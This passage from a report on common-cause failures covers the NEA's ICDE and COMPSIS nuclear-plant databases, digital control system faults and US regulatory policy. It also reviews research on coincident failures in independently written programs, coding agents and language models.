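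The study is more useful as a guide to what inspectors might look for. Work planning is a good candidate, since under a bad plan the same crew can work on every train with the same instructions. Pumps may also deserve attention because they account for about a third of these events but only 21% of the database.

ICDE's study of ageing is at an earlier stage. The analysts started with an international list of 64 ageing effects and 116 degradation mechanisms, found that the list did not link the two, and grouped them into broader categories such as mechanical, electrical and chemical. Mechanical ageing is the most common category so far, and diesels are the most common component. The analysts limited the study to 85 events, or 4% of the database, to keep it manageable, so that figure is not an estimate of the share of CCFs that result from ageing.

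### Which defences ICDE recommends, and whether plants use them

Several recommendations recur across the studies:

- Modify one train first, and change the others only after it has proved itself.
- After maintenance, a test or a modification, verify that the equipment works, as far as possible under the conditions of a real demand.
- Have someone independent check procedures, and the data and calculations behind equipment settings.
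- Assign different crews to different trains.
- When a component fails, tell other units and plants, and look for the same fault there.
- Monitor signs of slow damage, such as the flow in cooling pipes or an engine's oil consumption.

These defences work against different mistakes. Separate crews help if one mechanic tends to reassemble valves badly, but are little use if every crew follows the same wrong procedure, as in the grease example. An independent check of the procedure could catch that error, but wouldn't prevent bad reassembly. Some defences also have side effects, and Kreuser and Johanson warn that with more alarms in the control room, operators may overlook the important ones.

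Most of the support for these recommendations is expert opinion about what would have prevented a past failure. There is some direct evidence, as the NEA's report on modifications notes that in some events the measures it recommends had already stopped the failure from reaching every component. But ICDE does not compare plants that use a defence with plants that don't, so these studies cannot show how much any of the measures lowers the failure rate.

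I have found little evidence that plants or regulators have changed their practices because of ICDE. The reports are meant for designers, operators and regulators, and one of the project's formal objectives is to develop defences and indicators for risk-based inspections. But neither the phase VIII summary nor Chatri and colleagues' paper mentions a plant that rewrote its maintenance rules or a regulator that changed a requirement in response to a finding. The documented uses are mostly in risk calculation. The NEA mentions several national applications of the data, and the Nordic and German data book is a clear example.

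This is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Regulators run the data exchange in most member countries, and an inspector who learned something from an ICDE workshop would have no reason to publish that fact. Plants may also have adopted some of these practices on their own, since checking equipment after maintenance is an old idea.

The long-term fall in CCF rates doesn't show whether ICDE has reduced failures either. Most of the fall in the American record came before ICDE published its first topical study in 2015, although the project had already published reports on individual components. Its study of modifications followed in 2019. ICDE may have contributed to the decline, but better equipment, stricter national rules or less complete reporting may have contributed too.

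Members could use records they already have to test at least one recommendation, the advice to modify one train at a time. If plants have followed it, failures from modifications should now affect the whole group less often than they did in the study, where 30 of the 53 events did so. Repeating the study with newer events would show whether that share has fallen. To separate ICDE's influence from other causes, members would also need to find out which plants had changed their practice, and when.

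## The COMPSIS database of computer-system failures, and what became of it

In ICDE's study of plant modifications, the severe failures most often followed changes to instrumentation and control. Many plants have made a large change of this kind, replacing ageing analogue controls with computers, often because spare parts had become hard to find. COMPSIS gathered 99 events involving such computers in seven years. These were too few to calculate a failure rate, but some show in detail how one fault can disable several computers at once.

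### From a task group to a joint project

In 1996 the CSNI and the NEA's regulatory committee formed a task group to collect operating experience with computer-based systems. The group kept a trial database in Microsoft Access and wrote reporting guidelines, but early in 2003 it concluded that a joint project was needed to collect the data more thoroughly. According to NEA's report on the project's first three years, the CSNI endorsed the plan in December 2004. COMPSIS began in January 2005.

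As with ICDE, the members pooled their data because few countries have enough faults in safety-critical computers to draw conclusions on their own. They wanted to understand what caused the faults and develop defences against them, such as better tests. They also wanted to give national analysts a basis for including computers in their safety assessments.

Ten members took part in the first period, from 2005 to 2007: Finland, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Korea, Slovakia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United States and Chinese Taipei (the NEA's name for Taiwan). Japan and Slovakia left when that period ended. The Operating Agent was the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, although Norway was not a member.

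The NEA gives the budget as €100,000 a year. Ten members paying the standard fee of €10,000 would have covered this. The eight that remained after 2007 would have been €20,000 short if the budget and the fee stayed the same.

### What a COMPSIS record contained

COMPSIS defined an event much more broadly than ICDE does. A single fault or unexpected behaviour in one computer-based system counted, even if the system handled the problem and nothing outside it changed. A malfunction also counted if the computer was sound but a bad input caused it to malfunction.

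The analyst described each event as a chain from one or more root causes, through intermediate causes, to the reported event and its consequences. For each link, the analyst could name the system involved and any barrier that should have stopped the fault from spreading. If several causes contributed, the analyst could record whether all of them were necessary and in what order they had to occur. An ICDE record, by contrast, allows only one root cause.

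The analyst also coded the stage at which the fault entered the system, such as requirements writing or design. For software faults, the guidelines had ten categories, ranging from typing errors to faulty logic. A separate code recorded whether the failure was single, multiple, systematic or common-cause. The American definition of a CCF given in the guidelines is almost the same as ICDE's. Many of the codes had a confidence level, which the analyst could set to confirmed, expert judgement or merely reported.

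In some ways this was a better format than ICDE's for explaining what went wrong, but it had no equivalent of ICDE's population record. A COMPSIS record described the plant and the systems involved in the failure, but not how many similar systems had run elsewhere without trouble, or for how long. The project hoped to estimate failure frequencies "if possible", but without those figures its records provided no denominator for the calculation.

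### What the database held

By the end of the second period, the members had collected 99 events. Finished records for 82 of them were available to members, another ten were awaiting approval, and seven were unfinished. The events dated from the early 1990s to 2010.

NEA's final report on the project says in its summary and conclusions that 22 of these came from the first period, but its chapter on that period gives 40. The larger number is almost certainly right, because the report written at the time also gives 40 and breaks the total down by stage of completion. The 22 may be a mix-up with the 22 events from pressurised-water reactors mentioned in that earlier report. Starting from 40, the members added 59 events in four years, or about 15 a year.

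The final report classifies the 82 published events by how the failures were related:

| Type of failure | Events |
|---|---|
| Single | 47 |
| Common-cause | 16 |
| Multiple, dependent | 8 |
| Multiple, not classified further | 7 |
| Systematic | 2 |
| Multiple, independent | 1 |

These add up to 81, so one event apparently had no code. Common-cause failures make up about a fifth of the total. By comparison, 1.07% of American pump failures disable both pumps in a pair.

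The comparison is misleading because many single computer failures probably never reached the database. In a redundant system, a second processor takes over when the first fails, and the plant may have nothing to report. If only one in ten single failures was reported, the true number would be 470 instead of 47, and the common-cause share would fall from 20% to about 3%. Nobody knows what proportion was reported, so the 16 events show that common-cause computer failures happen but not what share of all failures they make up.

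Most of the early events also involved equipment of little or no importance to safety. GRS, which represented Germany in COMPSIS as it does in ICDE, found that fewer than 20% of the first 40 events involved equipment in the highest safety category, such as the systems that shut down the reactor. GRS found no clear pattern in the causes, which included hardware faults, software faults, bad data and bad documentation. It treated these results as provisional because most of the event records were still incomplete.

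### The study of forty events

In May 2011 a group of COMPSIS members examined forty of the events in more detail. They sorted the causes into hardware failures, human errors, software failures and "system issues". The last class covered problems between parts of a system, such as false signals, overloaded networks and badly designed redundancy. About 18 events fell under hardware or human error, and the rest under the other two classes.

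The members concluded that weak requirements were one of the most significant contributors to the failures. In these cases the programmers may have written exactly what the plant asked for, but the plant had left something out. One plant replaced the controller for its feedwater, the water it pumps into the reactor or steam generators to make steam. The requirements for the new controller did not allow for a mechanical failure in the device that positions the control valve, and the reactor later shut down after losing control of its water level.

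Other events came from small programming errors. A program controlling a machine tried to store 0.5, the result of a division, as a whole number, and the machine moved unexpectedly. At another plant, the software did not filter out "bounce", the repeated opening and closing of a button's contacts during one press, so an operator's command for the reactor's water level went far beyond the intended value and the plant tripped.

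The study's numbers deserve less weight than its examples, because NEA does not explain how the members chose the forty events, and the same event often appears under several causes. An earlier study, of 27 events in 2007, used seven root causes instead of four, so it is hard to tell whether the pattern changed as the database grew.

Reading related events together revealed a cause that the individual records did not show. Five of the events came from one site, where control systems had failed to switch smoothly to a backup. The first record listed a hardware fault as the cause, but when analysts looked at the whole sequence, they traced the problem to the internal design of the vendor's equipment. Based on the first record alone, it would have been wrongly counted as a hardware fault.

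### How the computers failed

The clearest example of identical software defeating redundancy involves a core protection calculator, a computer that shuts down the reactor if the fuel comes too close to its operating limits. Plant staff found that the installed software did not match its requirements document. The same discrepancy was present in all four channels, so staff had to declare all four inoperable.

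The NEA does not say whether the calculators would have given wrong answers in an emergency. A plant has to declare equipment inoperable when it can no longer show that the equipment meets its specification, so the software may still have worked.

A plant's automatic voltage regulator had two channels, so that one could control the generator's voltage if the other failed. But both depended on the same converter. When the converter broke, the plant lost control of the voltage and the reactor shut down. The members recommended giving each channel its own converter.

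The shared converter's problem differs in kind from the protection calculator's, although both defeated redundancy. The converter would appear on a wiring diagram, as would a switchboard that feeds two pumps, so it is an explicit dependence rather than a CCF. The published totals do not show how the members coded it, so some of the 16 common-cause events may also be explicit dependences.

GRS describes a software fault that was harder to find. During a routine test, a temperature reading jumped outside its range. Someone had changed the driver, the program that reads measurements from an input card, and the new version treated certain unsigned numbers (never negative) as signed (positive or negative).

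Suppose each reading from the card is a 16-digit binary number. Unsigned, these numbers run from 0 to 65,535. If a program reads them as signed, values up to 32,767 stay the same, but higher values turn negative, so 40,000 becomes −25,536. At this plant the temperature normally stayed in the part of the measuring range that the driver read correctly, so nobody noticed the error during operation.

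The second, redundant channel had the same driver and the same fault, and GRS classes the event as a CCF. The person responsible for the change had not realised what it could affect and had not ordered a complete test. If the temperature had risen into the faulty part of the range during a real disturbance, both channels would have given wrong readings, and comparing them would probably not have exposed the error.

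The NEA has published one COMPSIS record almost in full, as an example for analysts. It concerns the limitation system of a German pressurised-water reactor. This system reduces power or moves the control rods to keep the plant within its limits before the separate reactor protection system has to act. The plant had replaced the hard-wired version with software in 1998.

On 10 May 2000, staff wanted to repair a faulty neutron detector outside the reactor core. It was one of four in an assembly that they had to pull out as a unit. They first entered commands that marked the assembly's signals as "faulty", so that the computers would ignore them. The designers had not planned for anyone to remove the whole assembly, and earlier tests had apparently simulated removing only one detector at a time.

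The "faulty" marks spread through a second branch of the program to the part that issued commands. The system rapidly cut the generator's output while blocking the control rods. For 14 minutes the plant was without the limitation functions that prevent excessive power in parts of the core. The reactor protection system remained available throughout.

Other plants also allowed staff to remove these detectors while the reactor was running. At this plant, the new software also used them to calculate the power distribution in the core, so this familiar maintenance job now affected that calculation. The analyst coded two root causes, one in the requirements and one in the design. The operator later added software modules to stop "faulty" signals from spreading.

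In another event, a technician was replacing a part in a voltage regulator's control cabinet when light from a torch accidentally entered the end of an optical fibre. The fibre carried signals as light, and the controller connected to it failed. The plant lost the exciter, which supplies the generator's magnetic field, and then the generator. NEA's final report gives the torch as the cause, but GRS calls it only the probable cause in its account of what is evidently the same event. The plant revised its maintenance instructions and put warning notices on the cabinet.

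### Why the database stayed small

COMPSIS members discussed their shortage of events at several meetings. Many plants still used hard-wired safety systems, so there were few computers to observe, and redundancy hid some of the failures that did happen. The final report contrasts this with pipes, where having a second pipe does not hide a leak in the first.

Finding the cause of a computer failure could also take a long time. In June 2011, two of Germany's eight events were still unfinished. GRS was waiting for the plant operator to comment on one, and the operator and the manufacturer had not yet established the cause of the other. Some National Coordinators did not have the resources to enter their events promptly.

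France, Japan and Canada, which all had many plants with digital controls, were outside the project. Japan had been a member during the first period, but NEA does not explain why it left.

The shortage was made worse by COMPSIS's reliance on licensee event reports, which operators must send to their regulator. These were its main source, and each country's own reporting criteria determined what they included. The members planned to look into using maintenance databases, operating logs and vendors' records during the second period, but they probably made little progress, since NEA's summary of the finished project still describes its data as licensee event reports.

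Chatri and colleagues list four conditions for a successful data exchange: enough countries, data more detailed than event reports, legal protection for those data and a long commitment. COMPSIS had the legal protection but lacked the detailed data, and it lasted seven years. Its members thought that building a database suitable for statistics might take another decade, and they complained that some stakeholders expected too much from the early results.

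### How COMPSIS ended

In their final report, the members recommended a third period and said they expected more events as plants installed more computers. According to the report, the steering group had agreed to keep the Halden institute as Operating Agent until June 2014. The project had not yet achieved one of its original aims, a working method for using events to develop defences, and the members suggested this as a task for the third period.

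In December 2011, the month the project ended, the CSNI made a request about its future. In June 2012 the NEA's secretariat told the committee that ICDE was willing to add computer failures as a new component type "at no additional cost". This would preserve the COMPSIS data and allow qualitative analysis to continue. The final report, with its request for a third period, came out a month later.

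NEA's account does not give the committee's reasons. Cost is a plausible one. If its budget stayed constant, COMPSIS had spent about €700,000 centrally, or roughly €7,000 per event, and ICDE offered to do the work at no extra cost. Several countries also belonged to both projects and may have preferred to attend one set of meetings. But there is no published evidence that the CSNI judged COMPSIS a failure, or that the members withdrew their request.

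The transfer had one clear advantage, which is that Canada, France and Japan, the three countries whose absence the COMPSIS members had regretted, all belong to ICDE today. Hungary and Chinese Taipei do not, and Korea has since left.

The move also narrowed the scope, because ICDE does not collect single failures. The 47 single failures in COMPSIS would not qualify, though some of them could still matter to a designer. For example, a program that commands an impossible movement is worth knowing about even if only one machine in the plant runs it, because another plant may install the same program in four channels.

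### ICDE's digital record in 2026

Fourteen years after offering to take over the subject, ICDE has ten digital events, fewer than the 16 common-cause events that COMPSIS had already published in 2011. Chatri and colleagues count five of the ten as complete CCFs and none as partial. Some of the COMPSIS events may not have met ICDE's criteria, or their countries may not have recoded them, but the published figures do not show which of them are in ICDE.

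The ten events were recorded over only 59 group-years of observation, or about one event every 6 group-years and one complete CCF every 12. Diesel generators have had about one complete CCF every 200 group-years. Taken literally, these figures would mean that digital systems have complete CCFs about 17 times as often.

The main difficulty with this failure rate is that the 59 group-years seem very unlikely to include the systems that did not fail. ICDE's members operate 202 reactors, and if just 20 of these had one group of digital components each, they would accumulate 59 group-years in three years. The small number of complete failures matters less. If the 59 group-years did include the systems that did not fail, and the five complete failures occurred at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from one per 36 group-years to one per 5. This range is wide, but all of it is far worse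 than the diesels' rate.

Leaving out groups without failures inflates the rate, as in the earlier example of the ten countries, but here the effect could be much larger. Suppose the members have 200 digital groups and observe each for 5.9 years, for a total of 1,180 group-years. Ten groups have one event each, and five of these events are complete CCFs. The correct rate of complete failures is one per 236 group-years, slightly lower than the diesels' rate. If the members enter only the ten groups with events, the database will cover only 59 group-years, and the calculated rate will be 20 times too high.

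Collecting more data in the same way would not reduce the error. If every group in the database has exactly one event and 5.9 years of observation, the calculated rate will be one event per 5.9 group-years whether the true rate is high or low. The calculated rate then depends only on how long the coordinators chose to observe each group. Chatri and colleagues do not explain how the 59 group-years arose, so this may not be what happened, but any rate based on them would need that explanation.

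Other problems would remain even with a complete list of digital systems. An analyst would have to decide whether to count a circuit card, a channel or a whole protection system as the component, and that choice changes the number of groups. Plants also correct software once they find a fault, so a failure from 2005 may be impossible in the current version. Years of normal operation reveal little about a fault like the one in the temperature driver, which had no effect until the reading entered an unusual range.

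The absence of partial failures among digital systems looks more informative, since identical programs might be expected to fail together or not at all. Among ICDE's other components, about 39% of severe events (complete and partial CCFs) are complete. If digital systems followed the same pattern, the chance of all five of their severe events being complete would be less than 1%. But a group of two components cannot have a partial CCF, because two failures make it complete. Fans, which run no software, also have four complete failures and no partial ones. The sizes of the digital groups would help show whether small groups explain the absence of partial failures, but they are not public.

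ICDE's members appear to recognise these limits. According to Chatri and colleagues, they plan to look for qualitative lessons in the digital events, which could help designers, operators and regulators as new reactors rely more on computers.

### The DIGREL taxonomy

A PSA has to represent the ways a computer can fail, even without failure rates. In June 2007 the CSNI set up a task group on the reliability of digital instrumentation and control, later known as DIGREL. By the time COMPSIS ended, DIGREL was developing a taxonomy of failure modes, a common list of the ways these systems fail, for analysts to use in their plant models.

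The COMPSIS cases show why analysts need to distinguish between kinds of failure. At one plant, a noisy signal from an unused input port caused a false protective action and eventually shut down the reactor. The faulty temperature driver could have given both channels a wrong value when the correct one was needed. In a PSA, an unnecessary shutdown is a disturbance that starts a sequence of events, whereas a missing or wrong signal can prevent the plant from responding to one. An analyst who modelled both as "software failure" could not place them correctly in that sequence. The limitation system would need two entries, because it cut the generator's output unnecessarily and blocked the control rods at the same time.

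The two projects expected to help each other, and one National Coordinator took part in both. DIGREL could check its list for missing failure modes against real COMPSIS events, and COMPSIS could adopt DIGREL's terms when it next revised its coding guidelines, but it closed before making that revision. An analyst can use a taxonomy to decide which failures to include but not to estimate how probable they are, and more cooperation would not have changed that.

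### How the US regulator manages without failure rates

Regulators have to decide whether a plant may install a digital protection system even though nobody can say how often its software will fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires the applicant to assume that the software does fail. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, the applicant must analyse each postulated digital CCF and show that the plant has adequately addressed its vulnerabilities. The depth of the assessment should match the system's importance to risk.

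The policy calls this an assessment of defence in depth and diversity. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that another layer can act when one fails. Diversity here could mean adding a hard-wired circuit that shuts down the reactor if the computers do not. On a smaller scale, the COMPSIS members similarly recommended analogue parts for the timer that detects a stalled computer and for the switch that activates its backup, since a software fault in either could disable both channels.

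The earlier American policy dated from 1993. In August 2022 Dorman asked the Commission, on behalf of its staff, to accept arguments based on risk as well (*Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, 2022). This would let an applicant show that the plant was safe enough even without a second automatic system. The Commission adopted an expanded policy. The NRC published draft guidance on applying it in October 2023 (NRC, 2023) and the final version, *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, in May 2024 (NRC, 2024).

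Applicants can now use risk-informed methods, "best-estimate" methods or both. A best-estimate analysis calculates how the plant would probably behave after the postulated failure, using realistic assumptions rather than the most pessimistic ones. It doesn't need a failure probability for the software, because it assumes the software has already failed. The NRC's draft guidance also covered ways other than diversity to deal with the effects of such a failure.

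A risk-informed argument can sometimes work without the missing number too. Suppose a certain disturbance occurs once in 1,000 years, and operators using separate manual controls would prevent an accident in 99 cases out of 100. Even if the software failed every time, this disturbance would lead to an accident only once in 100,000 years. If the regulator accepts that frequency, the decision does not depend on the software's reliability.

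For a disturbance that occurs every year, the same reasoning gives an accident once in 100 years. To reduce that to once in 100,000 years, the applicant would have to show that the software fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 successful tests, and the tests would have to resemble real demands. Neither COMPSIS nor ICDE has data that could replace these tests. This lack of data matters more as an applicant relies more on the software itself and less on a separate backup.

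Requiring diversity therefore seems safer where common disturbances depend on the software. The German limitation failure supports the broader principle, since the separate reactor protection system was still available when the limitation system malfunctioned. But diversity does not prevent every failure. The requirements for the limitation system omitted the removal of the whole detector assembly, and a second team working from the same requirements could have missed it too.

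## Why programs and AI models fail on the same inputs

In the 1980s, researchers measured how often separate teams make the same mistakes in ordinary programs, and several groups have recently made similar measurements on AI models. Most of them find many more shared failures than would occur if failures were independent.

Exact copies of a program are the simplest case. Two pumps can at least wear out at different times, but a program doesn't wear out. It handles some fixed set of inputs wrongly, and an exact copy handles the same set wrongly. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that the failures look random only because nobody knows which input will come next.

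Copies can still help if they are not in exactly the same state. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of its software on loosely linked machines, and the pair survived 82% of software failures. Many of these faults appeared only under a rare combination of circumstances inside one machine. A difference in state would not have helped the plant with the faulty temperature driver, where both channels misread the same part of the measuring range.

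### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, and the computer uses the majority result. If the programs failed independently, two that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would fail together on 1 in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow, even if the teams never communicate. Their model starts with one input, x. Let d(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it, or equivalently the proportion of all the programmers who might have got the job whose programs would fail. Because the teams work separately, two programs both fail on x with probability d(x) × d(x). Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the last step is to average over all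 the inputs that occur in use:

P(both fail) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right is the result if failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is never negative.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with d = 0.5, and no program ever fails on the rest. An average program fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs, or 1 in 200. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be 0.005², or 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the variance in d. Adding the second program only halves the failure probability, from 0.005 to 0.0025.

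The teams in this example have not influenced each other. But if the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second fails too is 50% instead of 0.5%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input that comes up is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real task.

The same reasoning applies to machines. Pumps with no defect in common will still tend to fail together if some conditions, such as debris in the water, make them all more likely to fail. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on an earlier hardware model in which the failure probability varies with the operating environment.

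Voting can help even less than a simple backup. With three programs and a majority vote, the majority in the example is wrong half the time on the hard inputs, so the system fails on 0.5% of all inputs, as often as one program alone. If the programs failed independently, it would fail on about 0.0075%. Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If d were 0.7 on the hard inputs, for example, the vote would fail on 0.78% of all inputs and a single program on 0.70%.

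The model is hard to apply to a particular system because estimating d(x) would take many programs written for the same job, and a project with two or three doesn't have enough. An engineer can therefore tell from the model that the figure calculated by assuming independent failures is too optimistic, but not by how much.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to check fifteen conditions, many geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle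 of a given radius.

The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program so that the screening would not filter out common mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

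The programs were good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

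About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, others forgot one of the two angles for which they do. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

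Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the common faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Similar teaching does not explain the faults either, since every common fault they had identified affected programs from both universities.

Diversity still helped. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average failure rate under a majority vote was about 0.004%, roughly 17 times lower than the average for a single program. But a project builds only one system, so it can't rely on getting the average. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

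### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had measured careless programming rather than the method. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections that the work was a class project, that nobody had imposed a development method, that the specification was only six pages long, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment with six programs, the critics found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

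Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Only the faults were published for the experiment with six programs, so readers could not tell whether those programs failed on the same inputs. Counting identical faults misses some of these shared failures, because two quite different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, can cause failures on the same input.

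By the critics' own figures, further testing of the six programs after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical. Identical faults were thus 40% of those found after acceptance, compared with 2% before. Five faults are very few, but this is the pattern one would expect if testing catches individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. A tester who misunderstands the problem in the same way as the programmer will not write the test that exposes the error.

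The strongest evidence comes from a later experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. Its analysts, who included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

This history comes from one side of a bitter argument, but the published data support Knight and Leveson's narrow claim that separately written programs do not fail independently. The critics could still be right that stricter development would reduce the number of shared failures. Testing this would require developing programs for the same problem under both methods, which nobody had done at the time. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by another of the critics and two coauthors (Cai, Lyu and Vouk), still called fault correlation "a debatable topic".

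### Deliberately different methods

The students could choose their own approach. Knight and Leveson considered the resulting programs very different in structure and algorithms, but the programs still failed together. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a project makes its teams use different methods, for example different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

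P(both fail) = mean of (d_A × d_B) = (mean of d_A) × (mean of d_B) + covariance of d_A and d_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see how different the methods have to be, suppose that under each method 1% of inputs are hard, with d = 0.5, and the rest cause no failures. The result depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

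| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard under B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0025 | 100 times higher |
| Half | 0.00125 | 50 times higher |
| 1% | 0.000025 | Equal |
| None | 0 | They never fail together |

The methods have to eliminate 99% of the overlap to reduce joint failures to the number expected if failures were independent. Eliminating half of it would still halve the joint failures, which could be worthwhile.

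In practice, it is hard to know which differences in method will prevent shared failures. A new programming language changes the mistakes that depend on the language, but a student who misunderstands a circle will probably misunderstand it in any language. Airbus nevertheless required different methods for the flight-control software of its A320. Boeing decided against software diversity for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and systems engineers, and that communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. The incomplete requirements of the German limitation system suggest that Boeing's concern was reasonable.

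### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Producing 27 programs used to require 27 programmers. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code, can now produce one cheaply, and this has revived interest in writing several versions of the same program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agents, which used 23 models between them. Each model wrote three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests.

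| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | about 40 | 131 |

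The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but voting improved them by a factor of only 3, compared with 17 for the students' programs. The main reason seems to be a single mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, such a program wrongly reports that they don't fit.

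The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, presumably because of this mistake. If 18 programs share a fault, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three contain at least two of them, and the wrong answer wins the vote in those groups. Averaged over all groups, this gives 131 failures, which matches the reported average. Voting would therefore reduce the chance of failing on one of these inputs from 38% for a single program picked at random to 31% for a group of three.

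Voting therefore removed only about a sixth of the failures from the shared mistake. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one program that failed 10,469 times. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. It clearly helps when one program is unusually bad, but it offered little protection against a mistake that more than a third of the programs shared.

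Programs written by different agents or in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, this happened in 87 of 158 pairs from different agents and 81 of 146 pairs in different languages. The choice of agent did matter, since none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, but a developer could not have known that before the test.

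The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. It is 3.7 for all 48 programs but 155 for the Pascal programs alone, even though the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed was almost the same (429 and 419). A few very bad programs raise the expected number of coincident failures, which lowers the ratio without reducing the number that actually occur.

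The experiment covers one small problem, which has been public since the 1980s, so some of the models may have seen solutions to it during training. It also tested only one program for each combination of agent, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that research on AI-written code has mostly measured whether programs are correct and how different they look. Those measures don't show whether programs fail on the same inputs, so evidence on other problems is limited.

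### Errors that language models share

Most studies of shared errors in language models use questions with known answers, which makes failures easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the questions that two models both get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong answer. If a question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. In the study, errors were correlated, and substantially more so when both models were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture.

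That measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two accurate models could give the same wrong answer nearly every time both are wrong, but this could happen very rarely. Which figure matters depends on how the models are used. In a vote, two models do the most harm when they give the same wrong answer. If either model can stop a dangerous action, as either channel can shut down a reactor, what matters is how often both miss it.

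Some questions also have one wrong answer that attracts nearly everyone, so two models may agree on it without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it calculates the expected agreement from their error rates and from how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. The difference between actual and expected agreement shows whether the two are unusually alike.

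This figure is useful for finding out whether, say, shared training makes two AI models similar, but it would be the wrong one for deciding how much protection a second model gives. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, failures coincide because some questions are hard. A user who asks both AI models a question with a tempting wrong answer gets two wrong answers, whether or not the models are otherwise alike.

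*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on the same questions and counted complete failures in ICDE's sense, meaning questions that all 15 got wrong. There were 16 among 480 questions from a mixed set (3.3%) and 6 among 200 from a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro (3.0%). If the models failed independently, all 15 would be wrong on only about 1 question in 33,000, even if each model got half of the questions wrong.

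The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on the mixed set and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. The paper's main point is that such averages understate the risk that every model fails. A standard statistical model reproduces the observed number of complete failures only with correlations of 0.88 and 0.64, respectively. The same problem arises with the diesels ICDE covers, because the rate at which pairs fail doesn't determine the rate at which all four fail.

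Counts of 16 and 6 are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the count of 6 runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. An error in the answer key would also cause every model to be marked wrong on the same question. The paper uses re-graded answers, which may have removed some of these errors, but even a few remaining ones would noticeably change the result.

Correlations are even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at about 0.74 and 0.75. The average correlation was almost the same after the researchers removed questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training. For comparison, the paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

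If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts at a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance by only about 15%. At a correlation of 0.2, it would reduce it by 53%. The paper's description of the three models as a single oracle with noise is therefore fair for these questions.

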